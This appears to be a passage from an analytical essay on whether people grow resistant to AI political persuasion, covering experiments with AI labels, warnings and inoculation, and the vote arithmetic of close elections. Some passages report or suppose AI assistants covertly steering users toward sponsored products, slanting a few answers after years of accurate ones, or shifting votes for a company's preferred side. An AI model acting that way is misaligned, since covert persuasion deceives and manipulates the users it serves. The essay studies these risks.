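Response to online banner advertisements fell sharply in their early years. The first one appeared on the website HotWired in October 1994, and Digiday reports that 44 percent of the people who saw it clicked on it at first. Typical rates were about 2 percent in 1995, 0.5 percent in late 1998 and 0.2 percent in May 2000. In 1996, the advertising company DoubleClick also found that a person's chance of clicking on a banner dropped from 2.7 percent to below 1 percent by the fourth viewing, though some of the most interested people had presumably clicked already.

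Much of this was inattention rather than disbelief. The researchers Jan Benway and David Lane coined the term "banner blindness" after asking people to find information on a website. Of 71 participants, 55 did not recognise banners that could have helped them. They had apparently learned to skip anything that looked like an advertisement.

Campaigns that use AI to text voters could face the same problem. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that Americans and Britons judged such outreach negatively when a description made clear that it used AI and aimed to persuade. Few voters reply to these texts even now. If voters act on that judgement, fewer will reply as the practice becomes familiar, however persuasive the conversations are.

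The evidence on sales is less clear than the evidence on clicks. *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (2011) found that a 1 percent increase in a brand's advertising raised its sales by 0.12 percent in the short term, compared with 0.22 percent in a 1984 review. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, attribute most of the decline in such estimates to better statistical methods, so the drop may not be evidence of wear-out. With stronger corrections for bias, they estimate an increase of only 0.0008 percent in the short term and 0.03 percent in the long term. They also conclude that advertising has become more effective over time and that internet advertising now has the largest effect of any medium. Advertisers may have improved their methods faster than audiences learned to ignore ads.

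### Labels and warnings about AI

Several experiments have tested what happens when people learn more about the AI that is trying to persuade them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

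In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. In the strongest version, they also read about political donations by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

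In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned some of their 3,208 participants that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present only one side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared a simple AI label with the chatbot's instructions.

| What people read first | Change in the persuasive effect | Experiment |
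|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | None detected | Gallegos and colleagues |
| The chatbot is an AI | None detected | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| The AI may be biased, with no direction given | None detected | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| The AI leans towards the other party | 23% smaller (9 to 35) | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| The same, with Altman's donations and photograph | 28% smaller (16 to 40) | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
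| AI models can have instructions to persuade | 46% smaller (33 to 58) | Orchinik and Rand |
| The chatbot's instructions to persuade | About half as large | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |

The brackets show 95 percent intervals. The pattern fits the persuasion knowledge model, because people resisted when they learned about a motive or a hostile slant, but learning that AI was used made no difference by itself. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the label could hardly have mattered, since at least 98 percent of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The test by Gallegos and colleagues is more informative, because the AI label raised the share of participants who thought an AI had written the message from 31 percent to about 95 percent. The message was just as persuasive with the label as without it. However, the policies were not very divisive, so people had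 little reason to look for a hostile motive.

Earlier work was more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But such ratings poorly predict whether opinions change.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who received the stronger warnings wrote more and argued more, rather than simply losing interest. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, those who saw the chatbot's instructions also reported arguing back more, but they were not clearly angrier. This pattern looks more like persuasion knowledge than reactance.

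The percentages for two of the studies may understate how well the warnings worked. DiGiuseppe and Robison, and Orchinik and Rand, measured how far answers moved during a conversation in which the AI nearly always argued against a person's starting position. Random error in the first answers would produce some of that movement even without persuasion, so the warnings probably removed a larger share of the real effect than the percentages show. But a warning may have led some people to guess that the researchers expected them to resist, and to report less change than they felt.

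Warnings also came just before the conversation, when people were most likely to remember them. In ordinary life, someone might see a warning when signing up for an assistant and discuss politics with it months later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that people may also stop noticing a disclosure they see every day. Some warnings change what people think of an AI without weakening its influence, as *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found with 2,610 people and an AI that flattered its users.

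Resistance does not necessarily make people better informed. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and argued for the view most economists hold. Without a warning, 34 percent of people completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22 percent of those who received the strongest warning. A politician could use the same kind of warning to discredit accurate information.

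### Inoculation

Inoculation prepares people to resist a particular misleading claim by showing them a weakened version of it, with a rebuttal, before they meet the full claim. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o produced the rebuttals, which people either read as an article or discussed with a chatbot. A placebo group received AI-written material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles spreading rumours, for example that non-citizens could swing the result in Arizona.

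On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumours was 0.32 points lower in the inoculated group than in the placebo group (standard error 0.05). In a second survey the week after the election, the difference was still 0.20 points (standard error 0.08). Belief in election rumours that the material had not covered was lower by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later, so inoculated people seem to have become more sceptical of election rumours in general. Trust in the national election rose by 0.16 points, but that effect was no longer detectable after the election.

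These effects are small, equivalent to 2 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment also can't show that the forewarning itself caused them, because the material included facts that contradicted the rumours, and no group received the same facts after reading the rumours instead of before. Inoculation may have worked mainly as a competing message that arrived first. The rumours were also false claims about voting, so inoculation may not help against a selective but accurate case for a candidate.

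### Can people learn without a warning?

In the quiz experiments by Liu and colleagues, people became less willing to follow an AI during a single session. At the first of ten questions, they followed Claude's suggestion about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader's. Claude's lead shrank by about one point per question, while the human persuaders' success did not change. At that rate, the lead was about four points by the last question.

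The decline came mostly when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had stayed confident in a correct answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. These people could tell the AI was wrong because they already felt sure of the right answer to a factual question.

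Jones and colleagues found that participants learned to tell a reliable language model from an unreliable one when they were shown the correct answers, but not otherwise. Participants discussed science, logic and probability questions with a model that was consistently right or consistently wrong. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the reliable model 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable model 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent. Feedback worked less well on questions people were unsure about. In the first experiment, the final question was always one of these, and a model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 percent of people, compared with about 40 percent expected by chance.

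Even participants who noticed the model's errors could not tell whether those errors were accidental or meant to mislead them. Learning is even harder in politics, because voters rarely get clear feedback on whether an adviser was right.

People also often miss hidden persuasion by AI assistants. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a pair of experiments with 2,012 people, tested assistants that steered users towards sponsored books. Only 22 percent of those in the main persuasion group noticed any bias. When the researchers explained what had happened, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by only about five percentage points. Choosing a book matters less than voting, but the result suggests that people won't learn to resist a tactic they don't notice.

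### Can AI stay ahead of its audience?

Persuaders can adapt too. In the illustration above, AI would have to become 25 percent more persuasive in each cycle (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25) to keep its effect at 4 points. Chen and colleagues' two studies suggest that such progress is possible for a while, since newer models beat campaign advertisements that an earlier model had failed to beat. A model can also vary its wording endlessly, but it may still have recognisable habits. When Liu and colleagues had another model count repetitive rhetorical features in the quiz conversations, it found an average of 5.3 for Claude and 3.1 for people.

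People may be less suspicious of a familiar assistant than of a campaign's chatbot, especially if trust grows with use. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent, and a record of good advice helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. A company could therefore give accurate answers for years and slant only the few that mattered to it. Its reputation would be vulnerable, though, because DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a short message made people more suspicious of ChatGPT.

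Factual arguments may also work on people who know exactly what the AI has been instructed to do. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved towards its position, though only half as far as those who had not. This is the best evidence that persuasion knowledge alone would not eliminate the effect, at least on issues where opinions are easy to change.

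To find out whether audiences are adapting, researchers would need to repeat an experiment every year with the same model, the same instructions and new participants from the same population. If the model's effect fell, the public would probably have become more resistant. Testing the newest model alongside it would show whether AI was improving fast enough to offset any increase in resistance. Companies withdraw old models, including GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in their first experiment, so the test would require a model that researchers can download and keep.

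Existing studies don't allow this comparison because the models changed along with the audience, but experiments with AI labels offer a hint. Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr collected theirs two years later. Neither study found that an AI label weakened persuasion, so greater familiarity with AI does not seem to have made people generally distrust its arguments.

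A second experiment could test what people learn from experience. Researchers could have a random group talk to persuasive chatbots about several issues, reveal the chatbots' aim each time, and then test the group weeks later on a new issue without a reminder. If the group resisted better than a control group, they would have learned something about the method itself. If they resisted only on the issues they had discussed, a campaign could get around their resistance by switching to a new issue.

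## When does a very small shift decide an election?

A shift of a tenth of a percentage point can decide an election if the leading candidates finish close enough together. Kalla and Broockman call the effect of late campaign contact in general elections "essentially zero", which fairly describes how voters behave. Yet an effect of 1 voter in 800, their best guess, would have changed the winner of Michigan in the 2016 presidential election if one extra contact had reached everyone who voted there. Few races are that close, and nobody knows beforehand exactly where they will be. Winning a close race is also much easier than making an unpopular idea popular.

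### How many voters have to switch

Each voter who switches sides closes the gap between the candidates by two votes. For a candidate who is m votes behind:

switches needed to win = the smallest whole number greater than m ÷ 2

In November 2026, four candidates for the New Hampshire House of Representatives won by one vote, according to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026). In each race, one voter switching from the winner to the loser would have reversed the result. In a Pennsylvania state House race, the Democrat led by 28 votes before any recount (Walker, *Razor-close Pennsylvania state House election may be heading to a recount*, 2026). If 14 of the Democrat's voters had switched to the opponent, the race would have been tied, and 15 switches would have reversed the lead.

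A voter who switches between the two leading candidates changes the margin by two votes, while winning over a non-voter or a minor candidate's supporter changes it by one. The FEC's *Federal Elections 2000* records 2,912,790 votes for George W. Bush in Florida and 2,912,253 for Al Gore, a margin of 537. Gore would have won the state if 269 of Bush's voters had switched to him, or if 538 of the 97,488 people who voted for the Green candidate, Ralph Nader, had done so.

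Suppose a candidate is heading for a 10,000-vote defeat in a state with 5 million voters. The campaign reaches 4 million of them with one extra contact, and the contact wins over 1 in 800:

4,000,000 ÷ 800 = 5,000 switches

5,000 × 2 = 10,000 votes

The race is now tied, and one more voter switching sides would win it. The candidate's share of the vote has risen by 0.1 percentage points, and the margin has moved by 0.2. A campaign of this size and effectiveness therefore can't overturn a deficit of more than about 0.2 points.

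The example's figure of 1 in 800 is an uncertain estimate, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55 percentage points. At the bottom of the interval, the extra contact would drive away 11,600 voters and the candidate would lose by 33,200 votes. At the top, it would win over 22,000 and the candidate would win by 34,000. Reaching four voters in five is also optimistic. If the campaign reached three in ten, an effect of 1 in 800 would win over 1,875 voters, and the candidate would still lose by 6,250 votes.

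Mobilisation could close the same gap with far fewer contacts. A two-point rise in turnout among 500,000 of the candidate's supporters would add 10,000 votes. Working America achieved a rise of that size in North Carolina.

### How close recent elections were

In American presidential elections, nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to become president. The table shows how many voters would have had to switch to change the winner in some close contests.

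| Contest | Winning margin (votes) | Margin (points) | Switches needed | Equal to one voter in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President 2000, Florida | 537 | 0.01 | 269 | 22,000 |
| President 2016, Michigan | 10,704 | 0.22 | 5,353 | 900 |
| President 2016, Pennsylvania | 44,292 | 0.72 | 22,147 | 280 |
| President 2016, Wisconsin | 22,748 | 0.76 | 11,375 | 260 |
| President 2020, Georgia | 11,779 | 0.24 | 5,890 | 850 |
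| President 2020, Arizona | 10,457 | 0.31 | 5,229 | 650 |
| President 2020, Wisconsin | 20,682 | 0.63 | 10,342 | 320 |
| US Senate 2026, Mississippi | 5,611 | 0.58 | 2,806 | 340 |
| US House 2026, North Carolina 5th | 330 | 0.11 | 166 | 1,700 |
| US House 2026, Minnesota 1st | 317 | 0.10 | 159 | 2,000 |

The Michigan margin comes from 270toWin's *Trump Wins Michigan* (2016), and the other presidential figures come from official counts. The Mississippi figures come from Higham's *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory* (2026), which appeared before the state certified its result.

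Hillary Clinton would have needed all three of the 2016 states in the table to win the presidency. She would have carried them if about 38,900 of their nearly 14 million voters had switched to her from Donald Trump. In 2020, about 21,500 switches from Joe Biden to Trump would have given Trump the three states listed, but only a 269–269 tie in the Electoral College. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president, with one vote for each state's delegation, and Republicans controlled most delegations.

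If one extra contact switched 1 in 800 votes, contacting every voter once more would have reversed the result in Michigan in 2016 and Georgia in 2020, but the same candidates would still have won the presidency. Showing each person 22 more television ads than the opponent did would have shifted the margin by about half a point, which also would not have changed the winner in either year. The best of a thousand tested ads might shift the margin by 1.1 points, enough to have elected Clinton in 2016 and produced an Electoral College tie in 2020.

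Control of the House in 2024 depended on even fewer people. Republicans won 220 seats to the Democrats' 215, so three more seats would have given the Democrats a majority. The three closest Republican wins, in Iowa, Colorado and Pennsylvania, had a combined margin of about 7,300 votes. Fewer than 3,700 voters switching from Republican to Democrat, correctly divided among those districts, would have given the Democrats the House. But the Democrats had narrow wins too, including a California seat they won by 187 votes.

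In 2026, close races decided who held particular seats but not who controlled Congress. The Associated Press had the Democrat ahead by 330 votes out of 287,000 in North Carolina's 5th District, according to Inquisitr's *Virginia Foxx concedes North Carolina House race to Chuck Hubbard* (2026). In Minnesota's 1st District, a recount left the Democrat, Jake Johnson, 317 votes ahead of the Republican, Brad Finstad. MPR News' *Jake Johnson gives Democrats 260th U.S. House seat* (2026) reports that the candidates had challenged 152 ballots. Even if a state board moved all 152 from Johnson to Finstad, Johnson would still lead by 13 votes. The Democrats had won 260 seats, 42 more than the 218 needed for a majority, so reversing both results would not have changed control of the House.

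### How often this happens

The seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024 included 357 state contests, counting the District of Columbia as a state. In the official results, the margin was within half a percentage point in 12 of them (3 percent) and within one point in 19 (5 percent). Only three, Florida and New Mexico in 2000 and Missouri in 2008, had margins within the 0.2 points that the campaign in the example could overturn.

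For the presidency as a whole, close results have been more common. A shift of less than one point in every state's margin would have changed the winner in 2000 and 2016 and produced an Electoral College tie in 2020. That is three elections out of seven, though half a point would have been enough only in 2000. Seven elections are too few to give a reliable rate, and the parties were unusually evenly matched in this period.

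Most Senate races in 2026 were not close. Alaska's was one of the most closely watched, yet Mary Peltola won it by 12,521 votes, or a little over four points (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). That was still the fifth closest of 35 races, according to Sondagio's *Alaska Senate race 2026 result* (2026). Mississippi's was the closest, and Louisiana's was decided by 1.8 points in the unofficial figures in The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary*. So none of the 35 seems to have finished within half a point, and at most three finished within one point.

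Margins of a few votes are more common in small contests because fewer people vote. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, so the four who won by one vote hold 1 percent of its seats. In such a small district, an effect of 1 in 800 would often produce no switches, though knocking on a few more doors might win the seat.

### Why a small edge is hard to use

Campaigns must spend their money before they know which races will be close. Finstad had won his previous election by nearly 17 points (ABC News, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount*, 2026), and few people had expected the seat to change hands, according to MPR News. A close race was also unlikely in Mississippi, which Trump had won by more than 20 points in 2024 (Skinner, *Scott Colom vs. Cindy Hyde-Smith*, 2026). A campaign that had spent all its money in Alaska because forecasters were watching it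 would have needed to switch more than 6,000 votes there, over twice as many as in Mississippi.

A rough formula shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose forecasters expect a tie, and their errors follow a bell curve. Then, for a small edge:

chance that the edge changes the winner ≈ 0.4 × edge ÷ standard deviation of the forecast error

If forecasters expect a tie and the final margin has a standard deviation of five points around their forecast, adding 0.2 points to a candidate's margin has a 1.6 percent chance of changing the winner, and adding one point has an 8 percent chance. The five-point figure is only an illustration. In 20 such races, a one-point edge would gain one or two seats on average. If forecasters instead expect the candidate to lose by ten points, the chance that a 0.2-point edge changes the winner drops to about 0.2 percent.

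A company whose AI assistant has users in every state could try to persuade people everywhere, so it would not have to choose races in advance. But it would benefit only when its preferred side was narrowly behind. If it had shifted the margin by 0.8 points nationwide in each of the seven presidential elections, it would have changed the winner in two of them by always helping the Democrats, or in at most one by always helping the Republicans.

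A campaign that texts voters with AI would gain a much smaller edge, because so few people reply. If 1 percent of the voters texted have a conversation, and one conversation in a hundred still produces a switch on election day, texting every voter in Wisconsin in 2016 would have produced about 300 switches, but the losing side needed 11,375. The same campaign in Florida in 2000 would have produced about 600, more than twice as many as Gore needed.

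The opponent can use the same methods, and only the difference between the two campaigns' effects changes the result. If the opponent in the earlier example responds by reaching 3 million voters with equally effective messages, the first campaign's net gain falls from 5,000 switches to 1,250, and its candidate still loses by 7,500 votes. The gain also shrinks if persuasion fades before people vote. If only a quarter of the people a campaign wins over still prefer its candidate when they vote, it has to win over 20,000 to end up with 5,000.

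A campaign's effect may be large enough to win a close race but too small for the campaign to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 1 in 800, a simple two-group experiment would need about 2.5 million people in each group, which is everyone who votes in the example state. Even with good data on people's earlier preferences, it would need about 630,000 per group, far more than Working America's canvassing experiments included.

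When the margin is tiny, many small causes can each be decisive, so we can learn little from the result about how persuasive any of them was. Newsweek, which published Higham's report, also ran an article headlined "The Greatest Ever Political Ad That Helped Scott Colom Win Mississippi". The advertisement may well have produced the 2,806 switches that decided the race, but a debate, a news story or a change in the weather on election day could have done the same.

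### Winning a race and changing public opinion

A candidate who wins by 537 votes gets the same office as one who wins by millions. Someone who wants power can gain a lot from a tiny edge in a close election, even if campaigns can persuade only a few voters. If 49.9 percent of voters already support a candidate, the campaign needs to persuade only one or two voters in a thousand.

Making an unpopular goal popular requires a much larger shift than deciding a close election. Suppose 30 percent of the public supports a proposal to give one AI company control over national security decisions. Reaching a majority would take more than 20 points. If each contact persuaded 1 person in 800, that would take over 160 contacts with every person, even if each contact had its full effect and nobody forgot the message or heard a reply. A persuasive AI could move people faster. If everyone had a conversation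 with it that raised support by 20 points, about as much as Chen and colleagues found for college fees in 2026, and 40 percent of that gain lasted, support would rise to about 38 percent. People would probably also resist a proposal like this more than a change in college fees.

Politicians don't always need public support for what they do in office. A candidate could win narrowly on popular issues, then give an AI developer contracts or protection from regulation that most voters would oppose. This makes a small edge more dangerous than it looks. But the developer would depend on the politician's cooperation, and voters could remove the politician at the next election.

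Keeping power this way would require winning repeatedly. In an evenly matched race with the same forecast error as before, a half-point edge raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 54 percent. The chance of winning five such races in a row rises from 3.1 to 4.6 percent, if the results are independent. Holding office could make later wins easier, for instance through influence over the media or election rules, but that advantage would come from political power rather than better messages.

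Some changes also require much more than a bare majority. Amending the US constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states. The Democrats have 260 House seats after the 2026 election, their most since the early 1990s, but that is still 30 short of two-thirds.
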